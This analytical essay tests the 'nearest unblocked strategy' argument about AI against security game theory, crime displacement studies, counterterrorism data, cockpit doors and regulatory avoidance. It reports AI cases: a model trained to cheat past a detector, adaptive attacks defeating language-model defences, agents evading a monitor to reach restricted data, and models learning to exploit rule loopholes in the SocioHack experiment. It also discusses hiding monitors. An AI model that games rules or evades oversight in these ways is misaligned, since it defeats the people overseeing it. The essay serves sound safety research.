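Ward and colleagues trained a model that learned through practice to cheat in ways the detector missed. A planner that can't practise against a safeguard needs to know something about it before acting.

Suppose a museum has two wings and one night guard, who tosses a coin each evening to decide which wing to watch. A thief may know only that the museum has a guard. He may also know her policy, which is to toss the coin. Or he may know that tonight the coin sent her to the east wing.

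Anyone who knows how a wall, a lock or a published law works also knows what it will do on a given night. The planner can therefore pick a plan that the safeguard doesn't cover, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The museum guard tosses a coin to choose a wing, so a thief who knows the policy still has an even chance of choosing the wrong one. The argument then works only if the thief can also predict the coin toss, just as someone attacking a well-designed cipher needs the key as well as the design. A penalty in an AI's own objective can redirect the AI even if it has none of this knowledge.

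The coin toss is still a fixed, visible policy. The museum could print it on its tickets, because only the result of each toss is secret.

### One guard, two targets

Game theorists analyse such cases as *security games*, in which a defender divides limited guards among several targets and an attacker chooses which target to attack. In a Stackelberg security game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the defender (the leader) commits to a policy first, and the attacker (the follower) observes it before choosing. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) stresses that the commitment has to be absolute, because a leader who might go back on it gains nothing by announcing it.

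Suppose target A is worth 3 points to the attacker and target B is worth 1. The attacker loses 1 point if caught, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and there is one guard. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker takes B and gains 1. If the guard always stands at B, the attacker takes A and gains 3, the same as with no guard.

If the guard is instead at A with probability p and at B otherwise, the attacker gains an average of 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p from attacking A and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from attacking B. Raising p lowers the gain from A and raises the gain from B, so the defender does best when the two are equal. This happens at p = 2/3, where the attacker gains an average of 1/3 from either target.

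| Where the guard stands | What the attacker knows | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always at B | The policy | 3 |
| Always at A | The policy | 1 |
| At A two times in three | The policy | 1/3 |
| At A two times in three | The policy and each draw | 5/3 |

The defender loses nothing by announcing the probability of 2/3, because both targets are equally good for the attacker and it can't use the information to choose between them. By the earlier formula, the planner loses 2 points with a guard fixed at A and 2⅔ with the randomised guard, although both policies are public and neither ever changes.

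The gain disappears if the attacker can predict each draw. It then takes B when the guard is at A, which is two times in three, and takes A otherwise, for an average of 5/3. This is worse for the defender than leaving the guard at A permanently. Conitzer shows more generally that if the follower sees the result of each draw before acting, a leader who randomises can do no better than one who commits to the best single action. The benefit of randomising therefore depends on keeping the draws secret, and a far more capable planner might predict some of them.

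The defender also has to know what the attacker wants. If she believes that A is worth only 2 to it, she will calculate a probability of 3/5, and an attacker who actually values A at 3 will gain 0.6 there, almost twice what it would gain if she knew the true value. Police can make reasonable guesses about what a thief or a terrorist would attack. Guessing the targets of an AI with unknown aims would be much harder.

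### When announcing the policy can't hurt

Announcing a single action in advance is often a bad idea. Someone who announces that she will play rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to paper. But she can safely announce that she will play each option with probability one third. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a broader result. In a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a set of probabilities does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the same game with both players choosing at once.

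An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. The result is easier to believe given that the leader can always announce the probabilities she would have used in secret. An attacker in equilibrium has already predicted them correctly, so it learns nothing from the announcement. She may also find a better policy to announce. The exact statement compares ranges of payoffs, because an attacker indifferent between two targets may choose the one that is worse for the leader.

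Committing to a choice in advance can benefit the leader when the two sides' interests are not completely opposed. In one of Conitzer's examples, the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. The leader gets 1 point for Up and Left, 3 for Up and Right, 0 for Down and Left, and 2 for Down and Right. The follower gets 1 point for answering Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. If they choose at the same time, Up always earns the leader a point more than Down, so the follower expects Up and plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If she commits to Down, the follower plays Right and she gets 2. If she commits to choosing at random, with Down very slightly more likely than Up, the follower still plays Right and she gets almost 2.5 on average.

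The result holds only if the leader can commit to probabilities and the follower sees those probabilities but not the draws. It also requires exactly two players, since von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more. That excludes a government facing several AIs, or several companies each guarding its own data centre. Finally, the result assumes that the attacker would have predicted a secret policy anyway, so it doesn't cover cases where the attacker guesses wrongly and secrecy can do better than an announcement.

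Defenders often don't know whether an attacker has observed their policy. Undercover officers, for instance, are hard to observe. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) showed in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that in many security games a defender doesn't need separate policies for attackers who have studied her and those who haven't, because the best policy to announce is also an equilibrium policy against an attacker who can't see it. Their proof requires that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Air marshals don't always meet this condition, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. In simulations, the two policies nearly always agreed even when the condition failed.

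They disagreed much more often when the attacker could strike several targets at once, as a planner running many copies of itself might. Such an attacker is also harder to guard against. In the example with one guard, attacking both targets at once earns 2 − 2p. Under the announced policy that is 2/3 of a point, twice what a single attack earns. Even if the defender makes its best reply, raising the probability of guarding A to 3/4, the attacker still earns 1/2.

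### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this theory since August 2007. They set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and patrol its eight terminals with dogs, but they have too few officers to cover everything. Before 2007, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), they staffed one checkpoint all day and changed its location from day to day in a fixed sequence that eventually repeated. Anyone who watched for long enough could work out which roads would be clear on a given date.

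A program called ARMOR replaced the sequence. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) explain in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that it treats the police as the leader in a security game. It allows for several types of attacker, from petty criminals to well-organised terrorists, and doesn't assume that the police know which type they face. Experts estimate how much each target matters to each side. The program then calculates the best probabilities and draws a schedule from them, so important places get more attention but the schedule for any given day is unpredictable. Police can override a schedule, though Taylor and colleagues report that they had not done so.

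Taylor and colleagues, some of whom designed ARMOR, collected the evidence that it worked. In the mathematical model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability. If the model is right, the weighting matters a lot. They also cite laboratory experiments in which volunteers played pirates-and-treasure games for money and tried to beat different schedules. ARMOR's schedules did better than equal probabilities in every version, whether the volunteers could observe the defence perfectly, partly or not at all.

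Evidence from the airport itself is much weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at the checkpoints turned up firearms, and one vehicle contained 22. But nobody knows how many weapons passed through unnoticed. A larger budget had also let the police begin staffing several checkpoints a day, so randomising may not explain the finds. Researchers could not see the arrest figures they needed for a comparison with earlier years. They also could not measure deterrence, because that would require counting the attacks that people decided not to make.

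The experiments support the claim that a randomised policy can still work when it is observed, at least by human volunteers in a simple game. We don't know whether randomisation made the airport safer.

### Hiding a safeguard or advertising it

ARMOR appeared on local television and in *Newsweek*, and security experts thought the publicity helped deter attackers. A safeguard can't deter a planner that doesn't know about it. Suppose that in the earlier example a captured attacker loses 2 points instead of 1. If the guard stands at A with probability 5/8, an attack on either target now loses an average of 1/8 of a point, so an attacker who knows the policy does best not to attack. An attacker who has never heard of the guard expects to gain 3 points at A, so it attacks there and succeeds three times in eight. If the guard always stood at the same target, she wouldn't deter an attacker who knew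 this, because the other target would be unguarded.

But a planner that is deterred reveals nothing about its aims, as Redwood Research's story of the two AIs illustrated. The hidden guard would catch the attacker five times in eight. Developers who want to find out whether a weak AI is untrustworthy may therefore prefer to hide some of their monitoring, if they can tolerate the attempts that succeed. If even one success would be unacceptable, they have more reason to make the monitoring known.

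Secrecy can also protect a defender who is weaker than she looks. Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, modelled a defender who can tell the truth about her defences, lie about them or say nothing. Earlier models had found that telling the truth is never worse than secrecy when each side knows everything about the other's position. But if the attacker is unsure what kind of defender it faces, secrecy or deception can be strictly better in a single round.

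A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. A burglar would gain 3 points by breaking into a warehouse without an alarm and lose 2 by breaking into one with an alarm, but he can't tell which is which. If he believes that 70 per cent of warehouses have alarms, a break-in is worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2, or −0.5 points, and he stays away. An owner without an alarm is then safe as long as she keeps quiet about it. If he believes that only half have alarms, a break-in is worth +0.5 points and he tries one. Owners with alarms now want to prove that they have them, and once they do, the burglar can infer that the others don't. He breaks even at 60 per cent. An owner without an alarm could also put up a dummy box, but this stops working once the burglar suspects that too many boxes are fake.

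Attackers may learn about a computer system's defences by probing it many times before a serious attempt. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker-defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) found that secrecy and deception could still make a defence more cost-effective over repeated rounds, sometimes for more than one round at a time. How long a secret lasts depends on what each probe reveals and what the attacker stands to lose by making it. A program that receives an error message can often just try again, unlike a burglar who sets off an alarm and may go to prison.

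### Defences that failed once attackers studied them

Research on image recognition provides an unusually clear record of what happens when attackers can study a defence. A classifier is a program that assigns pictures to categories such as "cat" or "lorry". In 2013, researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer. Others proposed defences, and many reported high accuracy against the attacks known at the time. But those attacks were older than the defences, so the tests measured how well a safeguard blocked plans made without knowledge of it.

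Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine defences from a leading conference in "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018), all meant to work even if the attacker knew how they were built. Seven mainly made harmful changes to a picture harder to find by the usual methods, and did much less to eliminate them. Attacks adapted to each defence defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two, which trained the classifier to label altered pictures correctly, held up much better.

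Researchers who proposed later defences knew they had to test them with adaptive attacks, and many did. But in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020), Florian Tramèr and three colleagues examined thirteen published defences, most of which had come with some adaptive testing, and got past all of them. People who test their own safeguards may give up too early, or try only the attacks they had in mind when designing the safeguard.

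Progress since then has been slow. On a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, classifiers score close to 100 per cent when nobody has tampered with the pictures. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent under strong attacks that could change each pixel slightly, about 3 points above the previous record. They estimated that larger models and more data would raise the figure to about 90 per cent at most, partly because some attacks change a picture so much that people get it wrong too. Other researchers can prove that no change below a certain size, usually a small one, will alter a classifier's answer, and such a proof holds however much the attacker knows.

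Defences for language models have repeated much of this history. In "The Attacker Moves Second" (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent ones. The original papers reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the twelve more than 90 per cent of the time. The problem also extends to unpublished defences. In November 2026, the security laboratory Irregular found that agents receiving feedback from a fixed monitor reached protected information in 107 of 120 runs (Markovic 2026, *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*).

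These results are strong evidence for one part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that when a fixed safeguard has gaps, a planner that can study it or try it repeatedly usually finds one. The results don't show that the safeguards would have lasted if their designers had hidden them. The gaps were there before anyone published anything, and feedback can reveal a lot about a safeguard that nobody has described.

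### The price of secrecy

The image defences' designers also learned through publication that their work had failed. Suppose each independent team that examines a flawed safeguard has a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw. The chance that at least one team finds it is 36 per cent with two teams inside a company and 89 per cent with ten teams. A company that keeps the design secret gives up most of those extra chances, while a capable planner may find the flaw without seeing the design.

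A leak can also leave the defender worse off than if she had planned for publicity. Suppose she secretly keeps the guard at A and, as in the first version of the example, a captured attacker loses 1 point. An attacker that thinks the guard is equally likely to be in either place goes to A and loses a point. If the secret leaks, the attacker goes to B and gains a point. If the probability of a leak is q, the attacker's average gain is 2q − 1, compared with 1/3 under the announced policy. Secrecy is therefore better for the defender if q is below 2/3, which seems an easy condition to meet. But the attacker may not need a leak. If it reasons that any sensible defender would guard the more valuable target, it will go to B and gain a point anyway.

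Defenders can announce that a safeguard exists in order to deter attackers, let trusted outsiders test its design, and withhold details that would mainly help an attacker. The laboratory Irregular recommends something close to the last of these. It advises companies to keep a monitor's source code, its detailed error messages and the records of when it was triggered confidential, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian article *ИИ-агенту сказали «нельзя», а он услышал «ищи другой путь»*. But withholding feedback also makes it harder for an honest agent to correct a mistake, because the agent doesn't know why it was stopped.

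A leak does the least harm when the defender can quickly replace the secret, as with Kerckhoffs's keys. If someone learns where tonight's guard will stand, the defender may lose tonight, but tomorrow's draw is still secret.

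## Whether physical defences move attacks elsewhere

Locks, walls and metal detectors are fixed, in that they take longer to change than a guard's schedule, and visible to most people who pass them. How human attackers respond to them is therefore a fair test of the argument.

### Five ways to move a crime

Suppose the residents of one street fit stronger door locks. Criminologists distinguish five kinds of displacement. A burglar who used to work there may move to the next street (place), come on summer afternoons when people leave their doors open (time), pick garages instead of houses (target), climb in through a window (method) or take up shoplifting (type of offence). He may instead commit fewer crimes. Sometimes burglaries also fall in the next street, even though nobody there has fitted stronger locks. Criminologists call this a *diffusion of benefits*.

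Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for both effects in evaluations of *situational crime prevention*, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. They found 102 evaluations with usable information. Many covered several kinds of displacement, which gave about 570 checks in all. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks the results down by kind of displacement.

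| What might have changed | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion were about equally common overall, but nearly half the checks were about place, the only kind in which diffusion was more common. The other four kinds are closer to the happiness story, in which the AI changes the drug and not the town. Taken together, those four showed displacement in 28 per cent of checks and diffusion in 17 per cent, so even there most checks found no displacement.

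These percentages are rough. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each evaluation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating the results as a general guide. Some of the apparent displacement and diffusion is probably due to chance changes in crime.

Researchers need figures from three areas to find out whether displacement cancelled the gains. Suppose burglaries fall from 200 a year to 120 in the protected area, rise from 100 to 120 in a buffer zone around it, and stay at 1,000 in a similar area further away. The locks seem to have reduced burglaries in the protected area by 80 but moved 20 of them to the buffer zone, for a net reduction of 60. The weighted displacement quotient divides the change in the buffer zone by the change in the protected area, after adjusting both for the trend in the distant area. Here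 it is −0.25, and a value below −1 would mean that displacement had outweighed the gain. If burglaries in the distant area had also risen by a fifth, the extra 20 in the buffer zone would not be evidence of displacement.

Guerette and Bowers had enough data to work out an overall result of this kind for only 13 of the evaluations. When crime moved to nearby places, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

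Researchers have studied displacement more rigorously in *hot spots* policing, where police increase patrols in small areas with concentrated crime, such as street corners. Braga and Weisburd (2020) quote a US National Academies committee's 2018 conclusion that such policing reduces crime "without simply displacing crime". The Campbell Collaboration's systematic review, updated in 2019, covers 78 tests from 65 studies, 27 of them randomised experiments. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. Where researchers measured displacement and diffusion, the overall result was diffusion, meaning that nearby areas benefited too. Patrols can respond to what offenders do, unlike walls, so this is weaker evidence about walls than about visible protection in general.

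### Why many offenders don't switch

A casual shoplifter whose local supermarket tightens its security is unlikely to cross town to steal from another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that offenders know only some places and techniques, have limited time, and may find that rivals already control the next street corner. When they do switch, they tend to choose a nearby place and a familiar method, much as the term "nearest unblocked strategy" suggests. In the early 1990s, tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles reduced crime at the machines, with no sign that the robbers had turned to banks or other targets.

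Strongly motivated offenders, such as career criminals and people who steal to pay for drugs, are more likely to look for another opportunity than people who offended because it was easy. The average across all offenders may therefore not reliably predict what the most determined will do.

Diffusion seems to depend on offenders not knowing exactly where the extra risk ends. They hear that an area has become riskier, so they avoid the streets around it too. A burglar who knew where every camera was would have no reason to avoid the unprotected streets.

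### Crimes that move out of sight

Displacement is easy to miss when it is spread over many areas. Suppose new locks prevent 80 burglaries in one area and all 80 happen elsewhere. If they all happen in a single buffer zone that normally has 100 burglaries a year, researchers will notice the rise to 180. If they are spread evenly over 40 neighbourhoods that normally have 100 each, each neighbourhood gets only two more, and its total typically varies by about ten through chance alone.

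Offenders may also move to a district whose records the researchers don't have, or to crimes that often go unrecorded, such as shoplifting and internet fraud. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing accepts that the published figures for displacement may therefore be too low. Offenders prefer familiar places, so they are less likely to scatter widely, but they could still switch to an unrecorded crime close to home. A finding of no displacement usually means researchers found none in the places and offences they checked.

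### Metal detectors at airports

Terrorist groups resemble the planner in the argument more than shoplifters do, because they choose among many kinds of attack to serve one political aim. Hijackings worldwide averaged more than 16 a quarter until 5 January 1973, when US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors. Airports in other countries soon followed.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied the effects of airport metal detectors using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their model predicts the number of each kind of attack from recent numbers of all kinds, and estimates how much each series shifted when airports introduced the detectors. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports the main figures from their study. The detectors were associated with 14 fewer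 hijackings per quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds and 7 more assassinations.

The two economists explain this in the same way as a shopper's response to a price rise. A group has limited money, people and time, and divides them among kinds of attack so that the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected gain. A barrier that makes one kind harder has the same effect as a price rise, so the group does less of that kind and more of the others.

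Suppose a group has four units of effort and each attack takes one. Its first hijacking is worth 10 points, its second 7 and its third 4, because repeated attacks attract less attention. Its first four kidnappings are worth 8, 6, 5 and 3 points. The group does best with two of each, for 31 points. Metal detectors then raise the effort needed for a hijacking to three units. One hijacking and one kidnapping would now use all the group's effort for 18 points, so it does better with four kidnappings, for 22.

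Measured by the number of attacks, displacement is complete, since two kidnappings have replaced two hijackings, but the group has lost 9 of its 31 points. If the police had instead seized a quarter of its resources, it would have lost only 6 points but made three attacks instead of four. In *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, Enders and Sandler (2001) favour measures that reduce a group's resources, along with intelligence that makes every kind of attack harder. In their model, a group can also spend its resources on legal activities such as propaganda, so making all attacks harder may push it towards those. They call piecemeal protection "ineffective", which is too strong if it means that the group loses nothing, but they have good reason to worry about what the group does next.

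The clearest example is the United States' fortification of its embassies and missions in October 1976. Attacks on US diplomatic targets then fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military staff outside the protected buildings increased. Earlier attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, so assassination, the attackers' second choice, may have been worse for victims as well as for the attackers.

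### How far to trust the terrorism figures

Enders and Sandler's data cover only 20 quarters before airports introduced metal detectors, and many other things changed at about the same time. Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, found that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that courts had begun to impose prison terms averaging almost 30 years. Cuba, a common destination for hijackers, made hijacking a crime. A model that looks for a shift in early 1973 can't easily separate the effect of the detectors from the effects of these other changes.

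The increase in other attacks is even harder to explain. In their 2001 paper, Enders and Sandler examined fatal attacks. In one of their models, the long-run increase after the detectors arrived is about 8 fatal attacks a quarter. In another, the increase is 14, but spread over almost four years. The gradual introduction of detectors outside the United States might explain some of the delay, but such a slow rise could also have had political causes.

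Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that new hijacking attempts fell after metal detectors and police were added to passenger checkpoints. However, the policies they studied significantly reduced hijackings by people without terrorist aims, but not hijackings by terrorists. Someone who hijacked an airliner to get to Cuba had little reason to assassinate an ambassador instead. If the detectors mainly stopped people like that, some of the rise in other terrorist attacks was probably not displacement.

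A review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley (2006) combined five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, they estimated about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period, with no statistically significant effect on all attacks combined. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not five independent tests. Public Safety Canada says the review found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism. Airport screening very probably reduced hijackings, and some groups probably switched to other attacks, but how many did so is unknown.

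### The locked cockpit door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation authorities required airlines to fit large passenger aircraft with reinforced cockpit doors. Under the international standard, the door must withstand small-arms fire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and either pilot must be able to lock it from their seat. If both pilots collapse on an Airbus A320, cabin crew can enter an emergency code that opens the door after a short delay, unless somebody in the cockpit denies entry.

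The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, describes how Germanwings Flight 9525 crashed on 24 March 2015 while flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people aboard. The captain left the cockpit shortly after half past ten local time. Within 30 seconds, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend, and he kept the door locked. The flight recorders picked up the buzzer that requests entry, calls on the interphone, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. About ten minutes after the captain had left, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone aboard.

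The BEA concluded that the co-pilot, who had a serious mental illness, acted deliberately and had waited until he was alone in the cockpit. While alone on the outward flight that morning, he had briefly selected the same very low altitude several times, which the investigators thought might have been a rehearsal. The cockpit door was a fixed safeguard that he understood, as any pilot must, and it kept out the person aboard best able to stop him.

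The same thing had probably happened in November 2013, on a flight by the Mozambican airline LAM. The autopilot was repeatedly set to descend to the ground while the captain was alone in the cockpit. The voice recorder captured knocking and calls from outside, and all 33 people aboard died. But being able to get back into the cockpit doesn't always prevent a crash. In 1999, before the new doors were introduced, the captain of an EgyptAir flight returned to the cockpit during a similar descent and tried to regain control, but the relief co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and 217 people died.

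The door can also protect passengers from a pilot if he is the one locked out. In March 2012, a JetBlue captain began to behave erratically and left the cockpit, and the first officer brought in an off-duty captain. When the JetBlue captain ran back and tried to enter his code, passengers restrained him, and the crew landed safely.

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA accepted that this would make it harder for a pilot to crash an aircraft deliberately, but noted that pilots had done so with a colleague beside them, and that letting another person into the cockpit might create new security risks. It also considered fingerprint locks, keys for pilots who step out, and a door behind the lavatory. It recommended none of these because they would either weaken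 protection against hijackers or cost more for little or no gain in security. It judged attacks from the cabin to be the greater threat.

The door was meant to stop hijackers, but it helped the co-pilot carry out a different plan. He had not been redirected from another one. The formula for c(B) leaves out this kind of help, because it assumes that a safeguard only removes plans and so can never make a planner better off. A penalty in an AI's score fits that assumption, since it lowers the value of some plans and raises none, but a door can raise the value of a plan for whoever controls the lock. If colleagues could get in and stop an attempt six times in ten, it would succeed four times in ten. Behind a door that nobody can break, it might succeed nearly every time.

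### A wall compared with a penalty

A wall changes what an attacker must do to reach a goal but not the goal itself, whereas a penalty in an AI's objective changes the goal. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) similarly describes defensive measures as ways to increase the resources an attack requires or lower its chance of success.

Unlike a penalty, a strong door also doesn't need a description of the attack. The aviation standard mentions gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, but a door that withstands those will also withstand a kick, even if the standard doesn't list it. Metal detectors are closer to penalties, because they react to a single property of a weapon. Sandler calls such barriers "static inhibitors" and reports that terrorists responded to the detectors by using weapons that contained no metal.

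Physical alternatives also take energy, materials and travel, which widens the gap between the best plan and the next one. The AI in the happiness story only has to move down a ranking to get from heroin to cocaine, but a group that gives up hijacking for kidnapping needs a hiding place, supplies and people to guard the hostage, perhaps for months. A burglar who moves to a new district has to learn its streets and habits.

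Defenders face physical limits too. A penalty applies wherever the AI acts without further work, whereas each aeroplane needs its own door. Enders and Sandler doubted that any country could afford to protect everything, or that a free society would accept the restrictions. According to their 2001 paper, none of the 423 international terrorist attacks in 2000 took place in the United States, but 200 were against American people or property abroad. American targets overseas clearly remained exposed, though these figures don't prove that security at home drove attacks there.

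### Which premises hold for walls

Most physical barriers stay unchanged long enough for the argument to apply. Sandler complains that authorities were slow to respond even after terrorists had found ways past the detectors. Many burglars and shoplifters hardly look for another plan when a barrier blocks them, but the terrorism figures, though flawed, suggest that some organised groups do.

Whether the domain is rich, as the argument assumes, depends on what the defenders want to protect. A government has thousands of staff and buildings, so fortifying an embassy leaves a terrorist group plenty of other targets. If the aim is only to keep hijackers away from an airliner's controls, the cockpit door is close to a chokepoint, and it can keep them out even if they then attack something else.

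Physical defences only partly meet the visibility condition. Anyone can see that a barrier exists, but offenders seem to overestimate how far its protection extends, so people in the next street benefit too.

The evidence gives least support to the premise that the next plan will be nearly as good for the attacker and nearly as harmful to everyone else. In most studies of ordinary crime, offenders either did not switch or switched too little to cancel the gain. In the embassy case, attackers switched to a plan they had previously ranked lower, but they may have done more harm with it. Defenders therefore can't tell whether a barrier has made people safer just from how much it hinders the attacker.

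## Whether laws and institutions are evaded in the same way

Yudkowsky briefly compares the AI in his article to people who expect no punishment as long as they obey the letter of the law. When a government outlaws something profitable, he writes, such people very often switch to something similar that the wording barely fails to cover. He names no cases and warns that law-abiding people are a poor analogy for an algorithm, but legal history has many examples.

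A law punishes an act without making it impossible. Someone who still wants the same result can look for a legal way to get it, which tax lawyers call avoidance, or break the law and hope not to get caught, which they call evasion. Legislators, regulators and judges can then respond, whereas a fixed barrier such as a wall stays the same.

### Kane's cycle

In the late 1970s and early 1980s the economist Edward Kane described regulation and avoidance as a cycle, which he called the regulatory dialectic. A government imposes a rule, the firms burdened by it find a way to avoid it, and the government regulates again in response.

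American banking was Kane's main case. From 1933, the law barred banks from paying interest on current accounts and let regulators cap the interest on savings. The caps mattered little while market rates were low, but by late 1979 a bank could pay at most 5.25 per cent on an ordinary savings account, while Treasury bills paid more than 11. Banks gave new depositors toasters and other gifts. A savings bank in Massachusetts had already invented an account that paid interest and let customers write something that worked like a cheque but had a different name. Money market funds, which were exempt from the caps because they were not banks, collected people's savings and invested them at market rates.

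Kane expected the firms to move faster than the regulators, because a firm profits from each month's lead, while an agency has to notice the problem, agree on a response and defend it. Congress first confined the new accounts to two states, later allowed them nationwide, and in 1980 voted to phase out the caps on savings interest. Many economists thought the caps had always been a bad idea, so persistent avoidance may be a sign that a rule is not worth keeping.

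### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

Nobody can rerun banking history with harsher penalties or quicker regulators, but SocioHack, the experiment in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, does something similar in simulation. Of its 72 rule systems, 32 come from real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. The researchers removed the historical fixes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes in invented institutions. The last 20 move the same loopholes to fantasy settings, such as a magical academy, where a model can't rely on memorized knowledge of real law.

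In each round, a language model reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes six plans in ordinary prose. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second AI translates each plan into actions from a list the first model never sees, works out the consequences and scores the plan. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a patch to the rules, and later plans that violate the patch score nothing. The researchers use these scores to train the first model by reinforcement learning.

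After ten rounds, the model's plans had exploited the loopholes behind 61.25 per cent of the historical fixes, and 90.85 per cent of its plans matched at least one fix. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten fixes in its rule system. Four other models, trained in the same way, rediscovered the loopholes behind 46 to 52 per cent of the fixes.

Much of this success had little to do with patching. The researchers also had the untrained model write all 60 plans at once, without patches or learning, and those plans matched 53.75 per cent of the fixes. The untrained model beat the trained one in the fantasy settings, by 60.6 to 52.1 per cent, but did worse on the same loopholes in realistic settings. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models can find many loopholes in written rules more strongly than the claim that closing one loophole drives them to the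 next.

As with the ban on heroin, harsher penalties did not help much. When the researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring scheme by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still rediscovered most of the fixes.

The researchers then extended training to 100 rounds in five of the rule systems.

| Rules for | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score (from 0) | Plans that passed in the last round |
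|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salaries | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Loopholes kept accumulating, but the later ones were worth less. No run set a new best score after round 50, and in four of the five no plan passed in the last round. The researchers emphasise that many late, low-scoring plans kept the old exploit and merely described it in more compliant language. Even so, the patches made the exploit much less profitable, so c(B), the planner's loss, had grown. Fifty-odd patches may also have left little room for honest plans, which would be a serious drawback.

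The second AI is a crude substitute for an institution. People who checked its reading of the plans accepted it in about 90 per cent of their judgements, and the AI judge that compared plans with historical fixes agreed with people on 93 of 100 pairs. The researchers present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real economic damage. They did not test human review or later monitoring, and the simulation has no court that considers a rule's purpose or penalises past schemes.

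### Fentanyl and its analogues

In the happiness story, the programmers work through the official schedule of prohibited drugs, and the AI starts planning a new drug that isn't on it. Illicit chemists have done the same with fentanyl, a synthetic painkiller. They can change part of the molecule to make an *analogue*, a drug with a similar structure and often a similar effect, which the law may not yet prohibit by name.

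American authorities traditionally banned such drugs one at a time. To ban a drug permanently, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) needs a scientific review from the health department. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, records that the DEA requested reviews of 16 fentanyl analogues in 2019 and that the department had finished 15 by March 2021. At that rate, reviewing a thousand analogues would take more than 120 years. The DEA can ban a drug temporarily without the full review, but only after finding it.

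In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned, as a class, all substances that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change, including those nobody had made yet. Britain had used a definition of this type since 1986. China, then a main source of the drugs, adopted its own class ban in May 2019. Congress kept extending the American order and made it permanent only in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

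Reports of fentanyl analogues that no list named fell by 89 per cent after the American class ban, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. But the DEA had listed 11 analogues by name shortly before the ban, and the second figure leaves out 5,065 reports of those 11, according to a footnote in GAO's report. With them included, the drop is only 17 per cent. The fall to 787 is consistent with chemists losing interest in inventing new analogues, but many of the old ones were still circulating. *Surge in Fentanyl Toxicity Deaths in Jefferson Parish, LA, 2013-2018* lists six analogues and related chemicals in the parish's fentanyl deaths in 2017 and only one in 2018.

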